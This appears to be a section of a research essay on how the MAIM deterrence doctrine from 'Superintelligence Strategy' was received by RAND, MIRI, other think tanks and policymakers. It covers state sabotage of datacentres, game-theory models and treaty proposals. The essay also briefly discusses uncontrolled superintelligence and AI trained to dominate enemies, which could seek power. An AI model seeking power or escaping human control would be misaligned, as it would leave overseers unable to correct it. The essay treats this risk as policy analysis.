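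Wang sat beside Schmidt at the April hearing. According to the House Energy and Commerce Committee transcript, his opening statement had four themes, "dominate, unleash, innovate, and promote", and by domination he meant mostly a national reserve of government data. The statement did not mention MAIM. Asked about the power grid, Wang said it had to be secured because training a large AI system needs continuous power, and an adversary who could take down the grid by cyberattack would damage the country's ability to compete. Hendrycks had said a few weeks earlier that disabling the power plant beside a datacentre would be among the gentler ways to stop a dangerous project. Wang was talking about protecting AI training, rather than hospitals or homes, and he wanted to close off the route that his co-author preferred.

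In June 2025 Wang left Scale AI to lead Meta's superintelligence work. The move looks bad because he had just warned about bids for superintelligence. In his defence, "Superintelligence Strategy" does not call for companies to stop. Hendrycks told Frazier and colleagues that he assumed companies would go as fast as they could, and the paper objects to a state's attempt to dominate its rivals. This defence works only as long as outsiders can tell a company's project from a national one. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang worry that rivals will confuse the two, which is why they want inspections. Rivals could easily mistake a giant American laboratory with "superintelligence" in its name for a national project.

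### Who endorsed the paper

The only outright endorsement found comes from the Center for AI Safety's own advocacy arm, the Center for AI Safety Action Fund. In the Action Fund's *Statement on the Center for AI Safety’s Superintelligence Strategy paper*, its executive director, Varun Krovi, calls the paper's recommendations the "boldest, smartest, and most implementable" so far on AI and national security, and says that policymakers must act on them. The statement is good evidence of what the Center wanted from Washington, but it doesn't show that Washington agreed. It also describes the paper as "a call to action", which helps to explain why some journalists read its forecast of sabotage as a recommendation.

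Hendrycks says that unnamed national security people received the paper well, and they rank next in independence. They presumably have no stake in the paper, but the account is his, and "received well" might mean anything from agreement to politeness.

Independent commentators praise MAIM more for the question it addresses than for its answer. RAND's researchers mixed praise with doubt. *Mutually assured malfunction and the new AI cold war*, an opinion piece in the Washington Examiner, a conservative magazine, calls MAIM an "intriguing concept" and says that acronyms recalling the nuclear age are "undeniably effective". Neither remark implies a belief that threats of sabotage will stop anyone.

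At the April hearing, the committee's chairman, Brett Guthrie, said that hearing Schmidt speak at the Library of Congress and reading *Genesis*, Schmidt's last book with Kissinger, had given him "a sense of mission". This was praise for Schmidt rather than an endorsement of the paper, which Guthrie did not mention in his opening remarks.

No endorsement of MAIM has turned up from a named former official, serving or retired officer, legislator or independent scholar, though one may well exist in a speech, podcast or newsletter that nobody has catalogued. The paper did not become known for its supporters, and its only credentials were its authors' names.

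### What the name bought

Schmidt's name certainly drew attention to the paper, and he got most of the credit. The Washington Examiner piece calls the paper "his" and credits MAIM to him alone, in line with the headlines of March 2025. There is no way to know how much attention the paper would have received that month with Hendrycks as its only author. But when writers introduce a three-author paper by its second author, it is safe to assume that his name is part of why they are writing about it. The drawback was that some readers encountered the idea as Schmidt's, or Kissinger's, detached from the text that explains how deterrence is supposed to stay stable.

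The effect on policy is harder to find. The April hearing is the best-documented case of Schmidt influencing a legislator. Guthrie told the witnesses that the hearing grew out of the Library of Congress talk, and he held it before the full committee, which is unusual, so that every member could hear Schmidt. But the lesson Guthrie had learned, according to the House Energy and Commerce Committee transcript, was "the U.S. versus China, and who will win the war for AI", and Schmidt's prepared testimony gave him no reason to revise it.

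This casts doubt on Hendrycks's hope that officials who join the San Francisco school will work out the rest. Guthrie took AI very seriously, comparing its importance to that of the dollar's role as reserve currency, and concluded that America must win. Believing that AI will be immensely powerful is at least as good a reason to race as to hold back. To get from that belief to MAIM, a legislator also has to consider what the other side will do, and Schmidt left that part of the argument for his TED talk.

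His investments gave readers another reason for caution. Gizmodo had already pointed to his drone company. In his oral testimony he said he was investing in fusion, and in his written testimony he asked for targeted public investment in it. He had become chief executive of the rocket company Relativity Space in March 2025, and in the same written testimony he asked for "significant federal investment" in space infrastructure. At the Expo, according to Goldman, he described a military built around drones and said he wanted a small amount of the government's money to go to the companies that make them, many of which were exhibiting there. By 2026 he was also talking about his company in Ukraine and several datacentre businesses he had built.

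None of this shows that Schmidt was insincere, and the suspicion fits some of his proposals better than others. A reader has good reason to discount a rocket executive's enthusiasm for public spending on space. MAIM is harder to explain by commercial interest. Under it, the government would forgo a crash programme that would pay contractors enormous sums, and companies would not spend years making their datacentres proof against foreign states. One could answer that opposing a government project keeps AI in private hands, where people like Schmidt and Wang make their money, and that somebody would have to supply the cyberweapons Hendrycks wants. Still, in his testimony and talks of 2025 and 2026, Schmidt spent far more time on energy, drones and the race with China than on MAIM, the proposal with the least to offer him commercially.

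## Think-tank analysis

Schmidt's name brought MAIM attention, but defence analysts examined it most closely. Most of the analysis found so far comes from RAND, a nonprofit research organisation whose staff developed much of the American theory of nuclear deterrence in the 1950s. On 13 March 2025, eight days after "Superintelligence Strategy" came out, Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr (2025) assessed its proposals, above all MAIM, in *Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage*. Mazarr later restated their objections and proposed his own strategy in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*.

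### RAND's objections and the reply

The three analysts object mainly that MAIM would make war more likely, and they warn of "a hair-trigger balance of AI terror". Nobody can say in advance which step in a rival's AI programme should trigger an attack, so each government would watch the other's laboratories almost to the point of paranoia and might strike because it misread what it saw.

Think-tank analysts also doubted that the threat of attack was believable. Mazarr argues that neither country could hit hundreds of AI-related targets in the other's homeland without nuclear weapons, and that neither would have intelligence reliable enough to justify starting a war. A state that feared an attack might also hurry to build superintelligence so that it could prevent the attack.

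Hendrycks and Khoja's September 2025 reply is strongest against the charge that MAIM would cause a war. They argue that states would feel the impulse to sabotage even without MAIM. If so, RAND has blamed the doctrine for a danger that already existed. But their remedy depends on stabilising measures such as an agreement on which projects cross a line, and RAND objected that no obvious line exists.

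The objection that there are hundreds of targets applies mainly to missile strikes, which "Superintelligence Strategy" places at the top of its escalation ladder. A spy who corrupts a single training run needs to reach only one project. But the victim could restart the run, and losing a few months might not deter a government from racing.

*Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025), a guest commentary published in AI Frontiers a month before the reply, argues that MAIM depends on nations being able to see one another's progress towards superintelligence, and that this is harder than Hendrycks and his co-authors acknowledge. Mazarr's essay mentions the reply in a parenthesis, then repeats the 2025 objections without addressing its arguments.

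### Mazarr's alternative

Mazarr calls MAIM "probably the most widely-discussed diagnosis of and prescription for" the danger of conflict on the way to superintelligence. He is well placed to know, but the field is small and he helped start the discussion himself. He finds the idea compelling and says it "sparked a necessary debate", then contrasts his own argument with it.

Mazarr first disputes step 1 of the argument, the claim that a rival's superintelligence would be intolerable. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang compare a state that alone possessed superintelligence to the conquistadors facing the Aztecs. Mazarr thinks superintelligence will emerge through many small steps, at different speeds in different fields, and that a scientific discovery will still need years of validation and manufacturing before it gives anyone an advantage. In that case, no single breakthrough would let one country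 impose its will on the rest, so rivals would have no reason to attack to prevent one.

He fears a series of separate emergencies, such as someone using AI to invent a pathogen or attack a power grid, or a model doing serious harm that nobody intended. Bombing a Chinese datacentre would not help with most of these.

Mazarr's gradualism is a forecast about technology, and MAIM's supporters can reject it. He also concedes that perceptions will matter at least as much as reality, so a government that wrongly believed in a sudden leap might behave as MAIM predicts. His gradualism doesn't rebut the other half of step 1, the danger from a superintelligence that nobody controls. Mazarr accepts that some losses of control could be "profoundly dangerous" but treats them as shocks that a well-prepared society could absorb.

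He calls his alternative Resilient Equilibrium. The United States and China would formally promise not to attack each other's AI projects, which he describes as a mirror image of MAIM. The United States would collect as much intelligence as it could on foreign AI and keep investing so that it never fell decisively behind. Above all, it would prepare the whole country to withstand AI-related harm, partly by hiding, dispersing and hardening its AI facilities.

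The last measure is the opposite of what Hendrycks and his co-authors recommend. Mazarr's essay cites MAIM but departs from it, and he explains what he rejects and why.

Both sides claim the Cold War as a precedent. Hendrycks and his co-authors point to the treaty that limited missile defences and conclude that datacentres should stay exposed. Mazarr replies that MAIM "inverts the true logic" of the nuclear standoff. In his account, peace held because neither side could destroy the other's ability to retaliate, so striking first was pointless. Nuclear strategists wanted cities exposed and missiles safe. The two sides disagree over whether a datacentre is more like a city or a missile silo. The analogy can't resolve this, because a large AI project is both something a country would hate to lose and a possible source of its power to retaliate.

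### Work on sabotage that does not name MAIM

RAND has also published a good deal about attacks on AI projects, though judging by the summaries and introductions, it does not use the name MAIM. In September 2025 it published *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025) with Perry World House, a research centre at the University of Pennsylvania. The volume examines whether a race to AGI would endanger peace. The editors' introduction discusses preventive strikes at length but mentions neither MAIM nor "Superintelligence Strategy". The political scientist Sarah Kreps quotes Schmidt, but from his earlier book *The Age of AI*.

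Karl Mueller's paper is the most likely to cite MAIM, which he had criticised with Rehman and Mazarr six months earlier. According to the editors, he sorts the ways of averting an attack on AGI development into three familiar kinds. A state can make the attack look futile by hardening or concealing its facilities, threaten to retaliate, or reassure its rival through transparency or shared technology. MAIM relies on the threat of attack to restrain the racing state, whereas Mueller asks how that state can avoid the attack. He notes that retaliation works badly against covert sabotage because the victim may not know whom to punish. This also matters for MAIM, because a saboteur who can stay hidden has less reason to hold back.

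In the same volume, James Fearon, also a political scientist, challenges step 1 of the MAIM argument. He argues that AGI won't give any country a reliable way to disarm a well-prepared nuclear power, because the target can use decoys, disconnect its systems from networks or move its weapons, and the attacker can't rehearse the attack. If he is right, China could tolerate an American lead in AI much as it tolerates an American lead in aircraft carriers. According to the editors' summary, Mueller answers that leaders act on what they believe, so fear of a disarming strike could provoke an attack even if such a strike is unrealistic.

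Miles Brundage, a former OpenAI policy researcher, makes an argument close to steps 1 and 3. He writes that a state which thinks a rival is about to neutralise its nuclear deterrent may feel it has to strike first, even on incomplete information. He doesn't expect the danger to produce restraint by itself, because the Cold War balance took years of diplomacy and strategic thinking to settle, while the balance in AI could change within weeks or months.

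Brundage also disagrees with the MAIM proposal about security. He suggests a minimum standard of protection for perhaps the five or ten most capable AI projects, and thinks the US and Chinese governments might even want each other's projects to be well defended against attacks by either government. He compares the projects to the systems that control nuclear weapons, which each government would generally prefer the other to keep secure.

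Kreps disagrees with MAIM about speed. She believes the dangerous period is the long one before AGI arrives, when governments can only guess at one another's progress. She would therefore have countries move quickly and openly, publishing test results and records of computing use and electricity consumption. Hendrycks and his co-authors also want transparency, but they expect an openly visible sprint to very powerful AI to provoke sabotage, while Kreps thinks it could ease tensions.

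Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe explain that inspection would be hard because civilian and military AI often work in exactly the same way. Inspectors would have to look into economic and military secrets to learn what a system was for. Vaynman and Volpe propose that leading states and companies form a cartel and require military AI to carry distinguishing marks, such as separate hardware. Inspectors under the MAIM proposal would face the same difficulty, because they would also have to work out what a data center was for.

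RAND's *Exploring Instability Risks in the U.S.-China AI Rivalry* (April 2026) introduces Breakwater, a game designed to study when competitors would use cyberattacks or military force to slow a rival's AI. It also examines how beliefs about the pace of AI affect the risks players will take, and what makes the competition more or less stable. Players can presumably choose sabotage, since the game could hardly address these questions otherwise. RAND's summary doesn't mention MAIM, and it allows for a motive that MAIM leaves out, which is that a country might attack to secure its own lead.

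Breakwater could produce evidence about step 4. If players who expected sabotage slowed their own projects, that would somewhat support the deterrence argument, although people in a game risk much less than governments do. If they sped up or struck first, that would support Mazarr's view.

RAND's *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* presents a set of game-theory models of the United States and China, starting with a Prisoner's Dilemma in which each country can cooperate or sabotage. Each country gains more by sabotaging, whatever the other does, so both sabotage, even though both would gain more if they both cooperated. The paper finds that cooperation would produce the most economic growth but that the equilibrium is "a mutual sabotage policy".

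The paper's result differs from MAIM, despite the similar phrase. In the model, both countries carry out the sabotage, whereas under MAIM they only threaten it, and nobody attacks if deterrence works. Deterrence requires a state to believe that rivals will sabotage it if it races and leave it alone if it doesn't. The second belief is false in a one-shot Prisoner's Dilemma, so a country gains nothing from restraint. The paper's prediction therefore goes no further than step 3.

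Its later versions add "wonder weapons", repeated play and preemptive strikes, and according to the abstract each of these makes the competition worse. The result for repeated play is surprising because, in textbook versions of the game, repetition can sustain cooperation by letting each side punish a betrayal in the next round. A doctrine of deterrence depends on a similar mechanism.

In RAND's *Finding Common Ground in AGI Strategy Debates*, Predd, Baker and colleagues (2026) argue that humanity will benefit from AI only if people keep meaningful control over their lives, which requires a "global security architecture" stable enough for that work to get done. MAIM is one candidate for such an architecture. The abstract does not list or endorse it, but this means little because the abstract is only a few sentences long.

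Some of RAND's work on AGI starts from different problems. *Potential for U.S.-China Cooperation on Reducing AI Risks* (2025) opens with miscalculation and with misuse by rogue actors, and discusses ways to build on the 2024 agreement between Presidents Biden and Xi that humans, not AI, should decide on the use of nuclear weapons.

Based on their summaries and introductions, none of these publications adopts MAIM. The 2025 commentary evaluates it, Mazarr's essay contrasts it with his own argument, and the others address the same dangers in other ways.

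### Citations and silences elsewhere

The clearest citation of MAIM outside RAND comes from IAPS. Delaney divides the argument into three claims and reviews the reasons for and against each, along with the published critiques and replies. He neither adopts MAIM nor presents it just to argue against it. His version is less mutual because it starts from what China would expect and so treats China as the likely attacker.

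The searches found no citation elsewhere, but they were narrow. One was a news search for "mutual assured AI malfunction" with the words "think tank report", and the other combined the full phrase with the title of a CNAS report. Both used the same spelling of the name, and neither would find a discussion in Chinese.

| Institution | Search for MAIM | Result |
|---|---|---|
| RAND | Several publications examined | Cited in the 2025 commentary and in Mazarr |
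| IAPS | Publication on superintelligence deterrence examined | Cited by Delaney |
| CNAS | Full phrase with the title of its 2026 AGI report | No CNAS text with the phrase |
| Brookings | General news search | One article on AI risk, with no mention of MAIM in its summary |
| Chatham House (London) | General news search | One article on AI risk, with no mention of MAIM in its summary |
| Fudan University (Shanghai) | No separate search | A page on RAND's debate paper, with no mention of MAIM in its opening |
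| CSIS, CSET, Carnegie, Council on Foreign Relations | None | Unknown |

The last row is a gap in the record. Carnegie and the Council on Foreign Relations publish a lot about China and nuclear weapons, and either could well have discussed MAIM, as could CSIS or CSET.

CSIS's *Algorithmic Stability* examines how military AI affects deterrence between armed forces, for example by letting autonomous weapons escalate a clash faster than commanders can follow. MAIM is about deterring the development of AI itself, so a search for deterrence and AI can easily bring up studies on a different subject. The CSIS study mentions an "indelicate balance of terror", and the RAND analysts wrote of a balance of AI terror, but both phrases go back to "The Delicate Balance of Terror", a famous 1959 article by the RAND strategist Albert Wohlstetter. People who study deterrence share a vocabulary, so similar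 phrases are poor evidence that one of them has read another.

The articles from Brookings and Chatham House date from the alarm of September 2026. Brookings' *Is the AI existential threat real—and can regulatory action prevent it?* collects its scholars' views on the risks of AI and what regulators should do. Chatham House's *Is AI really getting out of control?* (2026) argues that Anthropic's warning should be taken seriously, but not used as cover for entrenching American laboratories or "escalating rivalry with Beijing". Search engines often return related pages that lack the exact phrase, so finding these two articles in a search doesn't show that either institution had MAIM in mind.

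Brookings' *Advancing human control of military AI* presents an American and a Chinese view of what the two countries could agree on. The proposals grew out of unofficial talks between Brookings and Tsinghua University in Beijing, according to BOL News' *US-China military AI race raises alarm over nuclear escalation*. Melanie Sisson of Brookings wants only humans to have the authority to launch AI-enabled cyberattacks on nuclear command systems or important infrastructure. Tianjiao Jiang of Fudan University wants a military hotline for incidents involving AI and a common definition of "meaningful human control". Neither government has adopted the proposals.

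A rule of this kind would barely affect MAIM. It restricts what a machine may start without permission, so a president could order a cyberattack on a foreign datacentre without breaking it. The hotline is more relevant because it could help a government find out whether a failed training run was an accident or an attack, and so avoid the sort of misreading that worries RAND.

Fudan University's *Finding Common Ground in AGI Strategy Debates* (2026) introduced RAND's debate paper to the university's readers three weeks after the paper was published. It describes a polarised argument between people who want rapid progress and people who see AI as a threat to human existence. The page is evidence that Chinese academics follow RAND's work on AGI, so they could easily learn of MAIM through RAND, but it isn't evidence that they have.

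### AGI programmes and the diffusion view

RAND has the staff and money to study this subject. Its *Center for the Geopolitics of AGI* uses research, games and meetings to help decision makers prepare for AGI's possible effects on national security. Its donors, as listed by Kreps and colleagues, include Open Philanthropy, Longview and the investor Jaan Tallinn, all known for funding work on catastrophic risks from AI. RAND states that donors have no influence over its findings, but their money can still affect the pattern of publication, because an institution with a centre for AGI will publish more about AGI than one without. RAND's history probably helps too, since a proposal modelled on mutual assured destruction is an obvious subject for people who study nuclear deterrence.

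The same few people produced much of this work. Mueller co-wrote the 2025 commentary, contributed to the September volume and co-wrote another strategy that favours resilience, *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026). Joel Predd edited the volume and led the debate paper. RAND's several publications on attacks against AI projects therefore reflect one group's sustained interest more than wide interest across the institution.

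A think tank with an AGI programme does not necessarily cite mutual assured AI malfunction, however. CNAS has a standing project, *Artificial Intelligence Security and Stability*, whose subjects include "systemic risks from U.S.-China AI competition". In August 2026 it also published *Superpowers and AGI*, a report on AGI and the two countries, whose executive summary begins by saying that this question has received "comparatively less rigorous attention". The report came out 17 months after "Superintelligence Strategy" and almost a year after RAND's volume, so CNAS probably knew of this work but did not think it had settled much.

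The difference may arise partly because the CNAS report defines AGI as AI that reaches human levels on a wide variety of tasks, while step 1 of the MAIM argument depends on far more powerful AI that could overwhelm a great power. An analyst can consider human-level AI very important for economics and military planning without concluding that China would go to war over it.

RAND's *Running the Right Artificial Intelligence Race* describes AI competition as a marathon in which countries gain by spreading the technology through their economies. It criticises national security circles for imagining a sprint that the first country to build AGI will win within a few years. Most of the paper is about how the United States should spread AI through its own economy. If the paper is right, the question of deterring superintelligence hardly arises, because no country is about to win a decisive victory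 for its rivals to prevent, and sabotaging one training run would do little to a technology that thousands of firms already use.

The National Institute for Public Policy (NIPP) reaches a similar position from a more hawkish perspective. It says that governments make a "category error" when they treat AI as a class of weapons that inspectors can count and treaties can cap, because AI is a general-purpose capability and the contest is over industrial inputs. It adds that a general slowdown would favour China, which is behind in advanced models and the hardware to run them. Although MAIM isn't a treaty, it depends on rivals recognising a dangerous project, which is difficult if AI is just part of the industrial base.

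Resilience also appeals to analysts who are not thinking about sabotage. Another RAND paper describes a "pentathlon" of five AI races and argues that a country able to withstand AI incidents could have an advantage in all of them. A government that hardened its datacentres for this reason would also remove some of the exposure that MAIM depends on, even if it never considered MAIM.

### Think tanks and official thinking

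In its funding statements, RAND says that it "independently initiated" its AGI volume, Breakwater and the paper on diffusion, and that it paid for them from its own income and from gifts. It names no government office as having commissioned them. The statements suggest that RAND's interest in MAIM is not a sign of the Pentagon's, even though RAND has done research for the Pentagon since the 1940s. The publications show what RAND's analysts and donors thought officials should consider.

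Officials may well have considered MAIM. RAND's AGI centre holds meetings for decision makers, and people in Washington move between think tanks and government. Officials who read RAND's work get a better account of MAIM than the newspapers gave, including the objections to it. But evidence that someone attended a meeting or changed jobs would show only that they could have heard the argument.

In Mazarr's reading of the public evidence, neither Washington nor Beijing seems to think the way MAIM describes. He writes that American officials assume they are ahead and can stay there. Most reports on Chinese officials suggest that they see a gradual contest, in which applying AI widely matters as much as having the best model. Mazarr thinks this could change if one sudden advance confronted either government with the prospect of strategic defeat. Hendrycks had the same situation in mind when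 he said he wanted his idea to be "lying around" for the day it became urgent, but Mazarr, in his work for RAND, advises officials to promise not to attack.

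## Later strategy papers

Anyone who proposes a complete strategy for advanced AI, unlike someone who only criticizes MAIM, has to decide what to do about sabotage. In 2025 and 2026, researchers published some plans that rely on sabotage, some that tolerate it for a while, and some that try to remove the incentive for it.

### A scenario in MIRI's list

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit in Berkeley, believes that superintelligence built any time soon would probably cause human extinction. In MIRI's *Refining MAIM*, an essay of April 2025, David Abecassis agrees that states will act when a rival is building superintelligence, but thinks MAIM is unlikely to deter them reliably. Like RAND's analysts, he finds no clear line that rivals could monitor. He also doubts that sabotage can stop a project, and expects leaders' decisions to be volatile under such high stakes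 and uncertainty.

A month later, *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (Barnett and Scher, 2025) included a version of MAIM, called Threat of Sabotage, among four scenarios for how governments might respond to advanced AI. In Off Switch and Halt, the scenario Barnett and Scher favour, countries build the ability to stop dangerous AI development on demand and eventually use it. In the US National Project, the US government races to control AI worldwide. Light-Touch is roughly the present arrangement, in which private companies develop AI under little regulation.

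They rate each scenario on four dangers. One is "lock-in", in which the world gets stuck with harmful values or a harmful regime, such as a lasting global dictatorship.

| Scenario | Loss of control | Misuse | War | Lock-in |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Off Switch and Halt | Low | Low | Low | Mid |
| US National Project | High | Low | High | High |
| Light-Touch | High | High | Mid | Mid |
| Threat of Sabotage | Mid | Low | High | Mid |

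The ratings are Barnett and Scher's own judgements. They rate Threat of Sabotage better than the National Project on two dangers and worse on none, so they agree with Hendrycks and his co-authors that it is better than a crash programme. But they give both scenarios the same rating for war, even though mutual assured AI malfunction is meant to keep the peace. They consider every scenario unacceptably dangerous except the one they favour.

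MIRI researchers write that the Threat of Sabotage "may be a default", which is close to the original claim in "Superintelligence Strategy", but they describe a different outcome. In "Superintelligence Strategy", countries can keep developing AI as long as none of them bids for dominance. In the MIRI version, every country keeps its AI at a low level because it fears interference, and progress stalls without any agreement.

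How long the arrangement lasts depends on what Barnett and Scher call breakout time, the time a country needs to secretly exceed the permitted level. If rivals take *d* days to detect a forbidden project and *r* days to disable it, and the breakout time is *b* days, the arrangement is stable only while *d* + *r* < *b*. Monitoring shortens *d*, and having sabotage methods ready shortens *r*. Countries could lengthen *b* by dismantling datacentres and chip factories, much as the naval powers scrapped warships under the Washington Treaty of 1922. AI systems that can do AI research would make *b* very short even with few chips. Barnett and Scher say that countries might then have to delete those systems, and that rivals would struggle to verify the deletion.

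Security must also fall within a narrow range, strong enough to keep terrorists out of AI projects but weak enough for rival states to spy on and disrupt them. The authors ask whether countries could agree to ban datacentres in bunkers or on submarines. This follows the same reasoning as the paper's advice against hardening, but is only a question for further research. They also ask whether sabotage can work repeatedly. Each attack uses up a method, and defenders learn from it, so the attackers might eventually run out of methods.

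Barnett and Scher do not want to stay in the Threat of Sabotage scenario even if it proves stable. Even if the United States and China stopped fearing each other, they could still rush to build superintelligence for profit, and a system that nobody controls would be just as dangerous. They value the scenario mainly as a possible route to an Off Switch, since inspections and smaller stocks of chips would help with both.

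### Deterrence as an alternative to racing

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025) discuss MAIM in *Against racing to AGI* while addressing a different question, whether racing to AGI serves a country's own interests. They use payoffs to show why many people think it does. A country scores 4 if it races alone, 3 if nobody races, 2 if both countries race, and 0 if only its rival does. This is a Prisoner's Dilemma like the one in RAND's model of sabotage, and each country does better by racing, whatever its rival does.

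The paper argues that racing is more dangerous than the original payoffs assume, and that the winner may not be able to dominate everyone else. In its revised payoffs, a country scores 3 if it races alone, 3 if nobody races, 1 if both race, and still 0 if only its rival races. Only the order of these numbers is meant to be taken seriously. Racing alone now gains nothing over mutual restraint, but a country still does better by racing if its rival does, so it needs a way to keep the rival from starting. The paper suggests cooperation and, more hesitantly, MAIM. A believable threat of sabotage would push the payoff for racing alone below 3, making restraint the better choice for a country whose rival was also holding back.

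They cite Hendrycks and his co-authors for a remedy, but earlier in the article they also cite the group's "Superintelligence Strategy" as one source for the claim that fear of a rival's AGI could lead to preventive war.

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum expect deterrence to slow AI development for a while but not stop it. Progress in algorithms and chips does not depend on one big site that a rival can attack. As these improve, and as engineers learn to spread training over many places, developers will be able to go beyond today's frontier without a giant datacentre. The delay could still be useful if people used it for safety research and for preparing society.

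They worry mainly about what happens if covert sabotage stops working. They expect governments and companies to protect AI projects better as the stakes rise, perhaps with large numbers of AI systems that find and fix security flaws. Better surveillance would also make spies easier to catch. If cyberattacks and covert sabotage became infeasible, a state could enforce MAIM only by threatening missile strikes. They imagine a government that wrongly believes its opponent is training a very advanced system in a particular datacentre, fires on it, and risks nuclear war. This could happen even if some covert methods still worked, because one frightened state without a milder option would be enough. They also point out that even countries with strong cyber forces have rarely used them to do severe, targeted damage in wartime.

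Leaving datacentres exposed, as Hendrycks and his co-authors advise, would avoid this danger. But the companies that own them want to keep out thieves, and defences against thieves may also keep out foreign intelligence services.

Another objection, from Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, is that the main decision makers "have to already believe in MAIM for MAIM to work". A government that has never considered that its AI project might provoke an attack will not hold back for fear of one. If this objection is correct, MAIM can't simply describe the current situation, because restraint depends partly on whether the people in charge have heard of the idea.

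They are undecided about how a long standoff would affect AI systems themselves. It might lead states to train AI to prevail over an enemy, which could encourage the AI to seek power. But states would probably train AI this way anyway, and a slower pace would give researchers more time to learn how to control it. They also can't say whether deterrence or a race carries the greater risk of nuclear war. They recommend enforceable international agreements first, and would consider deterrence most seriously if there were good evidence that a catastrophe or a rival's decisive advantage was close.

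### Riding out the transition

RAND's AGI Rideout strategy, published in April 2026, also draws on Cold War history but gives nearly the opposite advice. Frelinger and Mueller begin by arguing that leaders who believe the first country with AGI will gain an overwhelming and lasting advantage may race recklessly or attack a rival that seems to be ahead, even if that belief is wrong.

In nuclear strategy, a country could ride out an attack if enough of its forces would survive to respond later. In *AGI Rideout*, a RAND podcast episode from September 2026, Mueller compares the AI transition to the years between the 1950s, when people feared a surprise attack, and the late 1960s, when neither superpower could disarm the other by striking first. Crises became less intense because leaders no longer had to act immediately. Frelinger, who started at RAND as a nuclear analyst, calls time "an asset".

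For AI, the strategy relies on resilience and countermeasures. The United States would make its AI industry hard to cripple. An attack would then achieve little, so China would have less reason to launch one, and an American president who suspected sabotage could wait for better information before responding. The United States would also prepare to counter new military uses of AI quickly. China might then be unable to turn a lead in some kind of AI into a successful attack. If American leaders were confident of this, they would be less afraid of coming second and less tempted to take risks to avoid it.

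MAIM is meant to discourage a government from racing because its AI projects are exposed to its rivals, while Rideout is meant to discourage a government from attacking because its rival's projects would survive. The United States could begin Rideout alone, whereas MAIM requires both sides to remain vulnerable. Frelinger and Mueller do not try to slow AI down or to win the race. Mueller thinks governments have only limited influence over the pace of progress, and compares their position to taking a boat down unmapped rapids, where much of the task is to stay upright.

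Rideout's abstract does not mention MAIM. The best evidence that the paper discusses it is the *Analytical Evaluation Report* (2026), an unsigned blog review that appeared two days after the paper. According to the review, Frelinger and Mueller reject preventive attacks on AI infrastructure because these could set off a catastrophic escalation, and they criticise MAIM for assuming that states can tell when a rival is nearing AGI. A blog review is a weak source, but Mueller had co-written RAND's critique of MAIM a year earlier, so it would be surprising if he had not discussed MAIM here. Rideout therefore probably cites MAIM and clearly departs from it.

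The review also makes some criticisms that a supporter of MAIM could use. The strategy reportedly includes a new intelligence centre to detect destabilising uses of AI early, although its authors doubt that anyone can detect the approach of AGI. China might see hardened datacentres as preparation for a bid for dominance, and the MAIM paper advises leaving datacentres exposed because of that fear. If AI began to improve itself very quickly, a country that had survived the transition might only have postponed its defeat. The two authors have a partial answer to the first criticism, since a working weapon may be easier to recognise than a general level of intelligence. They answer the last with a forecast, which nobody can yet check, that the transition could be long and uneven.

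### Treaties and their enforcement

MIRI prefers a treaty. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues propose a coalition led by the United States and China that would limit the scale of AI training and restrict dangerous research, while people kept access to today's safe applications. Verification is central to the plan because the parties would not trust one another. Verification only reveals violations, so a treaty also needs a way to respond to them, such as sabotage.

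RAND's *Can AGI Rivals Hold Back?* uses a game-theory model to study when restraint could last. Each state first decides how closely to supervise its own AI industry. Then, in each round until AGI arrives, it can comply, race openly or cheat in secret. The researchers find that a state that can't see what its own companies are doing can't prove to a rival that it is complying. Fear of a shared catastrophe deters some cheating, but a state that cheats to get AGI first will stop only if it expects its rival to find out.

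Their most important result for MAIM is that verification becomes less effective as AGI seems closer, because little time remains to punish a cheat. The model does not include sabotage as a choice. Sabotage might partly avoid this problem, because it is meant to stop the project from being finished and does not require a long future in which to punish the cheat. But it has to succeed before the project is complete, which is the same condition that Barnett and Scher set with breakout time.

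The Multi-Sovereign AI Deterrence Strategy, posted on an online forum in 2026, openly makes sabotage part of enforcement. Its author builds on MAIM but sees two main faults in it. First, watching large training runs will not be enough. The author estimates that better algorithms let developers get roughly ten times as much out of the same hardware each year, so dangerous work could move to smaller, less visible sites. Second, two countries with equally good AI would still race to hand over their economies and armed forces to it, removing human control along the way.

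The strategy therefore puts most of the world's advanced computing power under an international organisation, which would develop AI in one or a few closely watched facilities. The author takes the European Coal and Steel Community as a model because it placed key industries of recent enemies under a common authority. The organisation could punish violations by cutting off a country's access, first to the best AI models and eventually to computing power in general.

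Member states would keep separate means of stopping dangerous work. A minority of them (the author suggests about 30 per cent) could switch off computing facilities remotely. In an extreme case, a single state could attack a facility with missiles, so the organisation would put its facilities far from cities. States could use these powers against a country that broke the rules, or against the organisation itself if somebody took control of it.

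The strategy keeps more of MAIM, including the remote sites and the deliberate vulnerability, than any of the others. It changes who makes the threat and what the threat protects. Many states threaten a project they share, instead of rivals threatening each other's projects. Countries without leading AI companies, such as France and Britain, would also gain a say.

The proposal would also use threats to help create the organisation. European states would announce in advance under what circumstances they might intervene, and use those announcements to press reluctant countries to cooperate. Strategists call this compellence, and generally consider it harder than deterrence because the other side has to change course in public instead of doing nothing. The United States would have to hand over most of its best computing facilities, which is far more than MAIM would require of it. The proposal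 is a forum post, and its author was still working on the full report and asked readers for objections. It shows that one reader thought MAIM worth extending, but it is not evidence of support from a government or research institution.

### A reference point more than a foundation

By late 2026, MAIM was a standard reference point in the small field studying the international politics of superintelligence. MIRI's researchers, the forum author, and Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum all discuss it by name, and Mazarr thinks it is probably the most widely discussed answer to the problem. For the main objections, Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum refer readers to Abecassis, RAND's 2025 commentary, and a critique by Wildeford and Delaney.

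*Building a U.S. National Strategy for the Artificial Intelligence Era* (Mazarr and Agachi, 2025) surveys existing strategy documents and offers six archetypal strategies for the United States. Its abstract does not name the six, so it is unclear from the abstract whether MAIM is one of them. Searches for the acronym may miss later papers that discuss the idea under Barnett and Scher's term, "Threat of Sabotage".

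Only the forum proposal builds its whole design on MAIM. Barnett and Scher, and Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, treat it as something that might hold for a few years while governments negotiate an agreement. That would still be useful, but it is a smaller role than MAIM had in the original strategy, which made deterrence one of its three parts.

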